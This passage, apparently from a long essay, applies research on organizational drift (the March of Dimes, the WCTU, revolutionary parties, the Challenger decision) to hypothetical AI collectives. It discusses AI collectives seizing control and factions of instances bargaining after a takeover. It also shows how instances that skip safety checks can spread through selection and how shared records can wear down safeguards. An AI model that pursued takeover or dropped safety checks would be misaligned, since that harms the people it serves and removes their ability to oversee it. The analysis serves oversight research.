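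Rival AI systems could last longer. Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions don't depend on human motives, so they would apply to a rival that controlled most of the world's chip factories. If the collective and its rival ran a joint committee to share electricity, the collective's members on it might begin to record the rival's priorities in the shared memory as settled policy, without noting that they began as concessions. A collective with a vague aim might also imitate a fast-growing rival, though the rival's methods might be good only for growth. Identical copies could be worse at resisting this than separate human organizations, since the copies would tend to find the same methods convincing.

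Even without a rival, the collective would have to divide its computing power among its units. In the water example, the planner sent more instances to the districts with the best figures. Selection requires that units differ, pass on their differences when copied, and grow at different rates, but it doesn't require any instance to want its unit to grow. Units can differ in their instructions, notes and tools, and a new district that starts with a copy of a successful district's files inherits its habits.

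This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of a small advantage in copying. In a large collective, 99 percent of instances use files that require a slow safety check, and the other 1 percent use files that omit it. The instances without the check finish more work, so in each round the collective makes 5 percent more copies of each of them than of each of the others. The ratio of instances without the check to instances with it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. Instances without the check make up half of the collective after *n* rounds, where 1.05ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94.

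| Round | Share that skips the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 10.4% |
| 94 | 49.8% |
| 150 | 93.8% |
| 188 | 99.0% |

With one round a day, the change from 1 percent to half would take about three months. With one round a year, which might be more realistic for human firms that open branches, it would take most of a century. The change is also hardest to notice in the early rounds. At round 20, an auditor who examined 20 random instances would have about a 59 percent chance of finding none that skipped the check. An auditor who examined 200 would almost certainly find at least one.

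The calculation leaves out chance, which could eliminate a variant that began with only a few instances. It also assumes the advantage stays at 5 percent. If skipping the check caused accidents that slowed the units down, their advantage might disappear before they made up half the population. Selection favors units that skip the check only while the damage falls on someone else or comes too late to affect the copying.

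Central allocation could stop the process. If a planner fixed the share of units without the check at 1 percent of the collective, they would never spread, however much work they finished. Even restoring the original proportions only every 20 rounds would keep the share from rising much above 2.6 percent. But the planner would have to know which difference between the units mattered and ignore the better output of those without the check. If it gave more computing power to units with better results, it would recreate the 5 percent advantage.

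Central allocation also makes mistakes spread faster. A planner that wrongly concluded the check was useless could remove it from every unit in a single round. But a planner could also keep a slow but valuable unit going at a loss, as donors did for the village banks, if it had evidence of the unit's value other than the figures that made it look slow.

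## What becomes of an organization's aim once it has won or failed?

A planner can defend a slow but valuable unit as long as it still has a job to do. But some organizations reach their goal, or realize they never will, while they still have offices, money and members who like working together.

Closing is the obvious choice for an organization that has won or failed, but its members may not agree that it is time. In 1865, with slavery ending, William Lloyd Garrison proposed dissolving the American Anti-Slavery Society. Most of those present voted to continue because black men still could not vote in most states. The society closed in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment.

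Research on this question mostly covers organizations that carried on, because those that close leave sociologists little to observe. In the 1950s, sociologists described three American campaigns that carried on in very different ways.

### Campaigns that outlived their cause

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. By 1954 it was collecting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer. A vaccine came into use the next year. The foundation then had to decide what to do with its volunteers' energy and devotion once the job was done, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*.

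In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills studied volunteers at the foundation now called the March of Dimes. Many had come to value the foundation itself and its way of working, and Sills expected it to find a new goal. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis. It later dropped arthritis, and it now describes its purpose as healthy mothers and strong babies.

The foundation could make this change because its fund-raising methods would work for almost any disease, and its strong national office could change the program for every local chapter at once. Basil O'Connor, who had run the foundation since 1938, led the change himself, so it is hard to call it drift, whether or not Perrow was right to suspect that the real goal had been broader all along.

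The Townsend movement had no use for its organization beyond its original aim. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to Americans over 60 if they stopped working and spent the money within the month. Supporters formed clubs across the country. In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which offered smaller pensions, and most of Townsend's supporters left over the following years.

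Sheldon Messinger (1955) studied what was left of the Townsend movement. Its leaders' main concern had shifted from winning the pension to keeping the organization going. The headquarters sold goods such as vitamin pills to members for income, and local clubs kept people coming with card games and other entertainment. Townsend had offered one specific plan, and once Social Security had taken its place in politics, the movement had little else to campaign for. But its elderly members still wanted company, so what Clark and Wilson call solidary incentives outlasted the purposive ones.

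The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) won its goal when national Prohibition began in 1920 and lost it when Prohibition was repealed in 1933. For *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, Gusfield (1955) read the WCTU's journals and reports, interviewed its leaders, and traced the social position of its local leaders from 1885 to 1950. Before Prohibition, the WCTU had presented temperance as a solution to the problems of the poor. After Repeal, it expressed moral indignation at upper-middle-class life. By then it no longer represented the dominant classes, and its local leaders came from further down the social scale.

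Gusfield pointed out that this did not fit theories in which movements adapt to their surroundings. An organization that wanted to regain its standing might have accepted moderate drinking. The change in the WCTU's leaders suggests why it didn't. People who would have welcomed such a compromise had probably left or never joined, and the women who remained cared most about abstinence. Half a century later, Rollins (2005) spent two years studying the WCTU and found it short of members and money, a condition she described as "persistence without performance".

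The Woman's Christian Temperance Union never gave up its goal of abstinence, but its reason for pursuing that goal changed from helping the poor to condemning well-off drinkers. A researcher who checked only the stated goal would have missed this change.

An AI collective that had finished a large task would probably be most like the polio foundation, because its tools and permissions could serve many aims and its coordinators could redirect every instance at once. It would not survive as a social club, since instances do not join for company. The WCTU hardened as members who disagreed resigned. Instances do not resign, but a contact list that leaves out objectors could have the same effect.

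### Revolutionary parties in power

An AI collective that has seized control resembles a revolutionary party in power more than it resembles the polio foundation, the Townsend clubs or the WCTU, which never governed anyone. Such a party has defeated the people who might have corrected it.

Max Weber called a leader's authority charismatic when followers obey because they believe the leader has extraordinary gifts. The first followers of such a leader have no salaries, careers or fixed rules. Weber considered this arrangement unstable because the leader will die or run out of successes, while the followers want the community to continue and to provide them with a secure living.

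Followers who lose a charismatic leader need a successor. They may look for signs of the right person, accept the leader's own choice, choose someone themselves, or turn to an heir. They can also attach the charisma to an office, so that a priest's blessing counts whoever the priest is. The followers' tasks become paid positions, and authority comes to depend on rules or tradition. Weber called this the routinization of charisma. In a 1919 lecture, he applied the idea to revolutions and warned that the faith behind them fades or turns into stock phrases, while the followers easily become ordinary office-seekers.

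Milovan Djilas saw something similar from the inside, as one of the most powerful men in communist Yugoslavia until the party removed him from its leadership in 1954. He was in prison when his book *The New Class* appeared in New York in 1957. Djilas argued that the revolution had promised to abolish classes but had created a new ruling class of party officials. The nation legally owned the factories, but officials decided how to use them and who received the income, which amounted to owning them. Djilas knew these officials well, but he was also a defeated opponent, and he wrote an indictment rather than a systematic study.

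Weber's account depends on followers needing a living, and Djilas's on officials wanting privileges. AI instances need neither, so both accounts have the same weakness as Michels's when applied to them.

Löwenthal's (1970) explanation, in *Entwicklung kontra Utopie* ("Development versus Utopia"), holds even if the rulers are sincere. Communist parties in poor countries set out both to create a classless society and to modernize the economy. A modern economy needs engineers, managers and extra pay for skill, and these bring back the inequality that the revolution was supposed to end. Parties tried several times to force society back towards the utopian aim, as China did in the Great Leap Forward, but each attempt damaged the economy. Löwenthal thought development would prevail over the utopian aim in the long run.

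A party can give up its aim in practice without saying so. Tucker (1967), in *The Deradicalization of Marxist Movements*, examined how Soviet doctrine changed in the decade after Stalin's death, when the leadership began to teach that war with the capitalist countries was avoidable. He thought that radical movements generally lose their radicalism if they survive for long without remaking the world, and that they may profess their ultimate goals more loudly as this happens. If he was right, frequent statements of a founding aim are poor evidence that anyone still pursues it.

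### Survival of the regime and survival of its aims

While Tucker asked why revolutionaries become moderate, Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, asked why they stay in power so long. Of the 355 autocracies since 1900, they found 20 that came out of a violent social revolution, in which a mass movement overthrew the old regime from outside the state and began to remake society. Of these 20, 71 percent lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies, and they broke down at barely a fifth of the annual rate. Revolutionary origins were still associated with longer survival after controls for economic growth, oil wealth and type of regime.

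Most of these regimes started out weak. A cautious ruler in that position would look for allies, but many revolutionaries seized property, attacked religious institutions or tried to spread the revolution abroad. Levitsky and Way attribute these choices largely to ideology, because they were too dangerous to make sense as a way of keeping power. Civil or foreign war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions.

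War destroyed a few of the revolutionary regimes. It left the survivors with a ruling group united by the threat, a strong army and police loyal to the party, and a society with few or no rival organizations. Revolutionaries who compromised early, as in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, provoked less resistance and built weaker regimes, which the military eventually overthrew.

War may not fully explain the pattern, because communist rule itself may have contributed. A review of Levitsky and Way's book, *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), points out that only six of the 20 regimes fully developed all three strengths, and that five of those six were unquestionably communist. Levitsky and Way excluded the communist governments of Eastern Europe that were under foreign control, but most of those developed the same strengths without a revolution of their own.

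Levitsky and Way measured how long regimes lasted, which does not tell us whether they kept their aims. Some regimes that lasted kept their aims and others did not, and the same is true of regimes that fell. The table uses Levitsky and Way's dates, but the judgments about aims are rough and are not theirs.

| | Largely kept its main aim | Gave up much of its main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted more than 30 years | Albania, 1944–1991: kept strict state ownership almost to the end | China, since 1949: brought back private business |
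| Fell within 15 years | Cambodia, 1975–1979: pursued its rural utopia until Vietnam invaded | Bolivia, 1952–1964: scaled back its reforms, then fell to a coup |

China is an unusually clear case of a regime that outlived its founder's aims. Mao's government set out to eliminate entire social classes, but the party later allowed private firms and, in the early 2000s, began admitting their owners as members. Mao left plenty of evidence that he would have objected. He launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 partly against colleagues he accused of taking the capitalist road. One of them, Deng Xiaoping, led the market reforms after Mao's death. The reforms were deliberate and helped a great many people out of poverty, so a change the founder would have rejected can still be good.

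Levitsky and Way found that unity among leaders seems to weaken faster than the other strengths that keep a regime in power. As the threat recedes and the founders die, ambition and patronage replace ideology and fear as the main bond among leaders. In the interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), Way says the Soviet siege mentality ended in the 1950s. By then nobody in the country worried about annihilation, and a well-organized party held the regime together instead.

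The police and the surveillance network lasted much longer, and in China they grew more capable. The means of control can therefore outlast the beliefs that led people to build them, and be used for other purposes.

Way also observes that having no organized opponents gave the Soviet and Chinese parties enormous room for error. They stayed in power even after their policies had caused famine. But the organizations they had destroyed could have held them to their promises. Likewise, the more completely a ruling AI collective had removed its opponents, the less we could infer from its survival about whether it was still pursuing its founding aim.

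### When the common enemy is gone

A shared opponent can hide disagreements about what to do after victory. Many of Ayatollah Khomeini's allies in the Iranian revolution wanted the Shah gone but resisted the Islamic republic he then created. In Russia, the Bolsheviks used the civil war to wipe out the other socialist parties. In both countries, the faction that won the struggle among the victors set the revolution's aims after victory.

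Power is useful for almost any aim, so AI instances with different final aims could all support a takeover, then find that they had not agreed on what to do next. No AI collective has taken control of a society, so we can only argue about whether this would happen.

Suppose half of a collective's instances ultimately want to cure diseases and the other half want to protect wild habitats. While humans are in charge, each group can direct 5 percent of the world's resources to its aim. If they take control together and divide everything equally, each gets 50 percent, so both have a strong reason to cooperate. After the takeover, either group can gain more resources only if the other loses some.

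They might still keep the bargain. If a fight would destroy 20 percent of the resources and leave the winner with the rest, a group's expected share from fighting is 80 percent times its chance of winning. This exceeds the 50 percent it gets by sharing only if its chance is above 62.5 percent, so two groups that know they are evenly matched would do better to keep sharing. Human factions often misjudge their chances, whereas copies with the same information would tend to make the same estimate. But if the group that managed the chip factories slowly gained strength, its chance of winning could eventually pass 62.5 percent, and the old division would no longer be in its interest.

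The opposing argument is that copies of one model may share a final aim in their weights. Khomeini and his allies wanted different things before they ever cooperated, but copies with a common aim would have no hidden disagreement that could emerge after victory. Their unity would not depend on an enemy, so it could outlast the threat that first brought them together. This argument holds only if the final aim comes from the weights, since different instructions were enough to divide the copies that Shen and colleagues tested.

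### Aims that have no end point

An AI collective might also share an aim that it could never complete. The March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, and it needed a new goal because the vaccine worked. No vaccine will ever finish its current work of keeping mothers and babies healthy. "Act in the interest of humanity" is a similar aim, since there will always be more to do.

Even a collective with an endless aim has to pursue it through particular projects, which can end. A collective that had spent years gaining control would have files full of advice on how to gain and defend it. If a coordinator asked a new instance what the collective should do next, the instance might study those files and propose more of the same, much as the staff in Scott's episode inferred their clients' needs from the programs they already ran.

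A collective can also keep postponing its aim without making any mistake. Suppose it controls 100 units of resources, which grow by 5 percent a year if it reinvests them. It can help people with 100 units now or with 105 next year. If it gives future people the same weight as present ones, waiting looks better. Next year it will face the same choice and can wait again. If it keeps waiting for 50 years, it will have about 1,147 units and will have helped nobody.

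This resembles Löwenthal's conflict between development and utopia, except that here the two never openly clash, because there is always a reason to postpone utopia for a little more development. In 1987 the Chinese Communist Party declared that the country was in the "primary stage of socialism", which would last at least a century from the 1950s. Some of its leaders may have sincerely believed this, but it also let the party keep its final aim without having to act on it soon.

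Growth could not continue at 5 percent forever. When it slowed, a collective that still held its original aim would start to spend its savings. Until then, an observer could hardly tell it apart from a collective that had come to value growth for its own sake. Every copy could accept the case for delay, so a shared aim protects better against a split among the copies than against all of them drifting the same way.

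A founding rule could make the delay easier to detect by requiring the collective to spend a fifth of each year's growth on its aim. Its resources would still grow by 4 percent a year and reach about 711 units after 50 years. That is less than it would have if it had waited, but people could see every year whether it was still helping anyone.

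## Does replacing the members change what an organization wants?

If an organization postpones an aim for 50 years, the aim has to survive the departure of nearly everyone who adopted it. The people who act on it will have learned it from others, perhaps in a slightly different form. Sociologists use the term socialization for the process by which newcomers learn a group's beliefs and habits. New members can weaken those habits by bringing a fresh view, or preserve them by accepting what they find.

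In an AI collective, each new instance starts without any memory of the work so far, so the membership is always new. But each instance has the same weights as the one it replaces.

### What newcomers have to learn

The psychologist Edgar Schein divided an organization's culture into three levels. In the version that Gordon (1991) quotes, the surface level consists of overt behavior and other physical signs, the middle level of the values that members state, and the deepest level of assumptions so familiar that nobody mentions them.

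Schein saw all three at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker he advised for many years. A visitor would notice open offices and loud arguments, and employees would say they valued initiative. Both rested on the assumption that people can't judge their own ideas, so an idea should be trusted only after it survives attack by colleagues. A newcomer who copied the arguing without sharing that assumption would just have been rude.

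Schein thought much of a culture comes from the founder. Founders hire people who share their beliefs, and they show by their reactions what they care about. If the organization succeeds, its members take the founder's beliefs as proven, though luck may have helped, and teach them to newcomers as the right way to think. Early choices may also be hard to undo. Zucker's review *Institutional Theories of Organization* (1987) cites research suggesting that an organization's structure is closed to outside influence except when it first forms or reorganizes.

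An AI collective would have several founders in this sense. The developer trains the weights, somebody writes the founding instructions, and the first instances write the first files, which later instances imitate. The collective would have more trouble preserving Schein's third level, unspoken assumptions. An experienced employee can pass these on by example over months of shared work, but an instance that learns mainly from files never sees the example. An assumption would survive a change of instances only if somebody had written it down or if the weights would produce it anyway.

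### How fast a false tradition fades

A small, still light in a dark room seems to move. Psychologists call this the autokinetic effect, and it is useful for studying group norms because people are unsure how far the light moves and listen to one another's estimates.

In 1961 R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell, the psychologist who formulated Campbell's law, used the illusion to create a false tradition. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness of prescribed norms*, a later article by MacNeil and Sherif, describes the design. Left to themselves, people said the light moved about 4 inches. In one condition, a newcomer joined three of the experimenters' accomplices, who claimed to see it move 15 or 16 inches. After each round of estimates, one accomplice left and another newcomer arrived. By the fourth round the group was all real participants, and the replacements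 continued after that.

Jacobs and Campbell had thought their strongest conditions might create a tradition that would last undiminished. The exaggeration lasted for several rounds after the last accomplice left, but then it faded, and starting with more accomplices made little clear difference. Each newcomer gave estimates slightly lower than the ones he heard, and the next newcomer learned from those.

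MacNeil and Sherif suspected the norm had faded so fast because it was extreme and allowed almost no variation. In their version, the accomplices' estimates spanned 7 inches, centered on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. The table gives the average estimate after all the accomplices had left.

| Generation without accomplices | Groups taught 12 inches | Groups taught 18 inches |
|---|---|---|
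| 1 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

In groups that never had accomplices, the average estimate stayed between 3.8 and 6.0 inches. If we take 4.75 inches as the natural level, the groups taught 12 inches lost about 12 percent of their remaining exaggeration per generation, and the groups taught 18 inches lost about 23 percent. From the fourth generation on, the groups taught 18 inches gave lower estimates than the groups taught 12. People seem to have trusted a claim less when it was further from what they saw, rather than discounting every claim by the same proportion.

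Each condition had only two groups, and the participants were high school boys with no stake in how far a light moved. MacNeil and Sherif noted that people can hold on to political and religious attitudes for generations, even after circumstances have made them harmful.

How hard a norm is to follow may also affect how long it lasts. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment in which Karl Weick and David Gilfillan had groups of three try to reach a target sum by each naming a number, without talking to one another. Some groups began with an easy method and others with a complicated one that worked. The complicated methods gave way to easier ones by the fourth generation. The easy ones lasted through all 11 generations, though the players could have chosen other methods that were just as easy.

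If AI instances behave like these players, a note to skip the slow safety check from the earlier examples could last for a long time because following it requires no extra work, whereas following a note to restore the check would require extra work from each instance.

### When the group is an organization

Lynne Zucker suspected that Jacobs and Campbell's tradition had faded because their participants were only a few strangers in a dark room. In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977), she used the same illusion but varied how she described the setting. Some participants believed they were just working with another person, some that they were taking part in an organization, and some that the person beside them held a titled office in it.

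The more institutional the setting seemed, the more uniformly participants passed on the exaggerated estimates, the better they kept to those estimates later, and the more they resisted someone who tried to change them. The light was the same in every condition, so the differences came from a few words describing the setting.

Zucker later argued that practices of this kind need no further justification and that punishing people who break them can weaken them, because punishment implies that there are attractive alternatives. She expected a routine to become more entrenched if the organization had written it down, followed it for a long time, and tied it to other routines that would have to change with it. English spelling, which MacNeil and Sherif mention as an arbitrary norm that has lasted for centuries, meets all three conditions. The standing procedures in an AI collective's shared memory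 could meet them too.

A brief experiment with strangers is far from a real organization, but the result may carry over unusually well to AI instances, because for them, too, an organization is largely a description they read. An instance might be more likely to follow a note headed "Standing procedure, planning office" than the same note headed "Suggestion from an earlier instance". Researchers could test this by giving many fresh instances the same bad advice under different headings and counting how many follow it.

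### Why some turnover helps

A group that never gets new members can also go wrong, because it may stop noticing its mistakes. This happens in March's (1991) computer model of how organizations and their members learn from each other, presented in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*.

The model's world consists of 30 facts, each of which can be one of two ways. An organization has 50 members, who start with random beliefs. On each fact, a member is equally likely to be right, to be wrong or to have no opinion. The organization also has a code, which stands for the beliefs in its rules and procedures and starts out blank. Two kinds of learning then go on in every period:

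- Members learn from the code. Where the code has a view that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with a fixed probability, which measures how strong socialization is.
- The code learns from the members who have more facts right than it does. It tends to adopt the view that most of them hold.

Nobody in the model observes the world directly. The code improves by copying well-informed members, and the members improve by copying the code, so each picks up the other's errors along with the truth. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, whether or not the code is right.

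March found that the code ended up most accurate when it learned quickly from members who learned slowly from it. Members who conform quickly give up their beliefs before the code can learn from the accurate ones.

Turnover can also bring in different beliefs. When March let members leave at random and replaced them with people who had random beliefs, the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. But if socialization was strong, moderate turnover still improved the code, because newcomers were occasionally right about something the code had wrong. If socialization was weak, turnover made the code worse, because people left before they had learned much. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helped and offset some of the harm from strong socialization.

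Turnover mattered most when the world kept changing. March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then decayed until it was no better than chance, because no member held a belief that differed from it. When each member had a 10 percent chance of being replaced in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

These gains came from the variety of the newcomers. March warned that the gains would shrink if the organization hired people who already resembled the code. Copies are a more extreme case. If all 50 members and every recruit started with identical beliefs, then under the model's rules the code could learn only what a single member knew, about 10 of the 30 facts. Turnover would then have no effect, and the code would decay to chance in a changing world.

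Real AI instances would do better than this, because they can observe the world. One might inspect a pump while another reads complaints from residents, and their different experiences could take the place of different starting beliefs. This should work for facts that anyone can check, but not where the weights lead every copy to misread the evidence in the same way, because replacement instances would misread it too.

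An AI collective could also arrange slow learning more easily than a firm can. March pointed out that no individual has an obvious reason to learn slowly while others learn fast, because the fast learners get most of the benefit. The collective could withhold its accumulated files from a tenth of its instances and compare their conclusions with everyone else's.

The code in March's model contains beliefs about the world, which can be right or wrong in a way that aims can't. His result therefore doesn't show that newcomers would improve an organization's aims, though varied newcomers could change them. But beliefs and aims are hard to separate in practice. For example, "the check rarely finds anything" is a factual claim, but a collective will give safety less weight if it believes it.

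### Who joins and who leaves

In March's model, members left at random, but people who dislike an organization are usually the first to leave. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built this tendency into a simulation, also published in 1991. Each member has a score for how well he fits the culture that management wants. Hiring sets the initial score, socialization changes it, and members with low scores are more likely to leave. They found that high turnover, which people usually regard as a threat to a strong culture, can make a culture more stable.

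An example with invented numbers shows how a firm's average fit can depend on who leaves. The firm has 100 employees. Half score 80 for fit and half score 40, so the average is 60. Ten leave, and the firm replaces them with recruits who average 60. If the ten who left were a cross-section of the staff, the average stays at 60. If they all came from the lower half, it rises to 62, even though the firm has neither hired better nor persuaded anyone. Repeated departures of this kind keep removing dissent. High turnover also quickly removes any unusual group of recruits, so the average stays close to the level that hiring and early training produce.

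The stabilizing effect depends on the firm's ability to choose and train its recruits. During the Second World War the American army could do neither in its usual way. Enlisted men had traditionally addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" MacNeil and Sherif report that a year into the war only a few old soldiers still did so. Turnover was one cause, since many draftees had arrived with no such custom at home. It had also become easier for an enlisted man to become an officer, which probably made the custom seem stranger.

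To change what an organization wants, newcomers also need its members to listen to them. *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* presents a later model by Carroll and Harrison in which every member influences every other, and the strength of each connection changes with how similar the two people are. If people pay more attention to those who resemble them, an organization can take in many outsiders and learn little from them.

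Some organizations hire people who hardly need socializing. Zucker cites Pamela Tolbert's study of law firms, in which firms that hired more of their recruits from the law school their older associates had attended relied less on formal reviews and training. New members of an AI collective are like these recruits, since they have all had the same training as the existing members.

The filter in Harrison and Carroll's simulation would hardly work on copies. An employee who resigns takes his objections with him. But if a collective shuts down an instance that objects to a plan, a replacement that reads the same facts will tend to object for the same reasons. To get rid of the objection, the collective would have to change what the replacement reads.

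### The same newcomer every time

Complete replacement by an identical newcomer has no close human parallel. The newcomer adds no variety, but it brings the dispositions in its weights, which the collective's history has not changed. It may therefore move the culture back towards those dispositions, as each newcomer in the dark room moved the estimates back towards 4 inches.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong this pull might be. One generation is a complete replacement of the collective's instances, and the model has four quantities:

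- *a* is the weights' default, meaning what a fresh instance would do with the founding instructions but without the accumulated record.
- *c* is the recorded culture, meaning what the record tells instances to do.
- *w* is the newcomer's deference to the record, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (follows it completely).
- *u* is the share of the record that each generation rewrites to match its own conduct.

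An instance's conduct is a mixture of the record and its default, *wc* + (1 − *w*)*a*. The rewritten part of the record takes this value and the rest stays as it was, so

new record = (1 − *u*)*c* + *u*[*wc* + (1 − *w*)*a*]

When we subtract *a* from both sides, we get

next gap = (1 − *u*(1 − *w*)) × (*c* − *a*)

Suppose a fresh instance would carry out the slow safety check on 90 of every 100 jobs, but the record now recommends it on only 50, a gap of 40. With *w* = 0.8, an instance that reads the record checks 58 jobs (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90). If its generation rewrites half the record (*u* = 0.5), the new record recommends 54 checks, and the gap falls to 36. The gap shrinks by a tenth each generation, so it halves in about 6.6 generations.

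The result depends heavily on deference. The table shows the number of checks per 100 jobs recommended in the record, with *u* fixed at 0.5.

| Deference (*w*) | Generations to halve the gap | After 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 76 | 85 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 27 | 59 | 66 | 79 |
| 1 | never | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If a generation lasted a day, a collective with *w* = 0.8 would undo half of a bad habit within a week, without anyone noticing the habit or deciding to change it. With *w* = 1, nothing would correct the record, however many fresh instances arrived.

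Deference also determines what happens to random errors, such as a careless summary. A collective whose instances followed the record perfectly would be the most likely to wander, because nothing would correct these errors. Suppose each rewriting typically adds an error of 3 checks, up or down. With *w* = 0.8, the pull toward the default keeps correcting old errors, and the record typically ends up within about 7 checks of the default. With *w* = 1, the errors accumulate, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 30 checks after 100 generations.

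### Where the pull leads

The pull is towards the weights' default, which may differ from what the founders wanted. If the founders had asked for the check on 99 jobs in 100 and the first instances had written this into the record, the same process would lower the figure towards 90. Instances that were too eager to finish their tasks, as OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol was, would gradually weaken a safeguard that the founders had added to restrain them. Similarly, the estimates of the participants in the dark room drifted back towards 4 inches, although the light had never moved.

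The pull can also destroy useful knowledge. The record might contain a lesson the collective learned when a town flooded, such as that one type of valve fails in hard frost. If a fresh instance would not expect this, low deference to the record weakens the warning just as it weakens a bad habit. Turnover harmed the code in March's model in the same case, when members learned slowly and left soon. A collective would do best to defer strongly to the record about facts and weakly about aims, but a single note often contains both.

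New instances might also reinvent a practice that outsiders had deleted from the record, if the weights predispose them to it. This is one possible reason that message boards used by OpenAI's agents in 2026 reappeared after they were removed.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats deference as constant, but the results from the groups taught 18 inches suggest that people defer less to a more extreme claim. If instances do the same, a collective would correct a sudden, large departure from its default faster than the formula predicts. Small departures would last longer. Instances might keep trusting a record that moved away from the default in small steps, even if they would have lost trust in it had it moved all at once.

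The formula also assumes that every instance reads the same record and has the same role. An instance whose role is to defend a procedure might defer to the record much more than an auditor would.

It leaves out selection too, which could work against the pull. In the earlier example of selection, the collective made 5 percent more copies in each round of instances that skipped the check. If a round is as long as a generation and a fresh instance would never skip the check, the two effects can be combined:

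- With *w* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.5, the pull removes 10 percent of the skipping per generation. Selection adds back at most 5 percent, so the habit dies out.
- With *w* = 0.95, the pull removes only 2.5 percent. The habit spreads from a small beginning until nearly half of the collective skips the check, and stays there.

A modest change in deference can therefore decide whether a bad habit disappears or takes over half the collective.

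Finally, the formula assumes a fixed default. If the collective trained new weights on its own record, the default would move towards the recorded culture. The gap would shrink, as it does when the pull works, but because the newcomers had changed. A fresh instance would accept the new habits as natural, so it could no longer show how far the collective had moved.

Researchers could measure deference to the record by giving one set of fresh instances the founding instructions alone and another set the same instructions with an altered record, then comparing their conduct. If the first set checked 90 jobs in 100, the record recommended checking 50, and the second set checked 58, deference would be (90 − 58) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.8. They would have to repeat the test for different kinds of advice, because an instance that readily takes a shortcut recommended in the record might still refuse to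 harm anyone if the record recommended it.

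## What does a shared record preserve, and what does it distort?

An instance that defers to its collective's record adopts the record's mistakes along with its lessons. Human organizations have the same problem, and they made some of their worst decisions when the facts that could have prevented those decisions were already on file.

### Where an organization keeps its past

In a 1991 article, James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson wrote that organizations keep what they have learned in individuals' memories, culture, routines, roles and the layout of the workplace, as well as in files. If a hospital learned about infections after a patient died, the lesson might survive in an old nurse's memory, a story that staff tell newcomers, a hand-washing routine, the post of infection-control officer, and a sink beside every door.

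Walsh and Ungson thought only individuals could fully preserve the reasons for a decision. A hospital might install a sink and adopt a routine to stop a particular infection. After the nurse who remembers the reason retires, the sink and the routine remain, but nobody may know which infection they were meant to stop. The hospital can then keep following the routine without being able to tell whether it is still needed.

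An AI collective would have no long-serving member like the nurse, so the reasons for its decisions would survive only in writing.

### Lessons that are wrong from the start

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organizations turn past results into routines that guide later behavior. This process can go wrong even when everyone is trying to learn.

One danger is superstitious learning, in which people credit a result to the wrong cause. Argyris and Schon give the example of managers who introduce a policy, see profits rise and conclude that the policy worked, when the cause was an improving market. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* looked for this in US bank mergers. The more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse the next merger tended to perform. Mergers are rare and their results are hard to judge, so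 managers can gain confidence faster than skill. The effect was weaker in banks that had written down what they learned, which is a point in favor of records.

The other danger Levitt and March describe is the competency trap, in which skill at an inferior routine keeps people from learning a better one. Suppose a crew repairs 10 pumps a day with its usual method. A new method would allow only 7 a day at first, but 15 after a month's practice. If the crew tries the new method for a week and compares the figures, it will go back to the old one. March also noted that getting better at existing procedures makes experimenting with others less attractive.

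AI instances don't need a month of physical practice to switch methods, but a collective's scripts and notes would still accumulate around the method it already used. An instance that tried another method would have to work without them. If it then recorded "tried this, slower", every later instance that read the note would have a reason not to try that method again.

### How an exception becomes a precedent

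The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through it. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years about damage to the rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. The damage became acceptable in steps:

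1. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, gas eroded one of the main rings, which the design did not allow for. Engineers cut deeper grooves into test rings and found that they still sealed, so they judged this much erosion acceptable.
2. Erosion returned in early 1984. It was no worse than the amount they had already accepted, so it seemed to confirm that they understood the problem.
3. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that a good deal of soot had blown past the main rings. Thiokol called this undesirable but acceptable, since a second ring stood behind each main one.
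4. On a flight in April 1985, a main ring failed to seal and gas eroded the ring behind it. NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each time, engineers noticed a warning, acknowledged the risk, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew safely, and the flight became evidence for the next review. When Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in the cold of January 1986, they argued against a long series of approvals, several of which they had helped write. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

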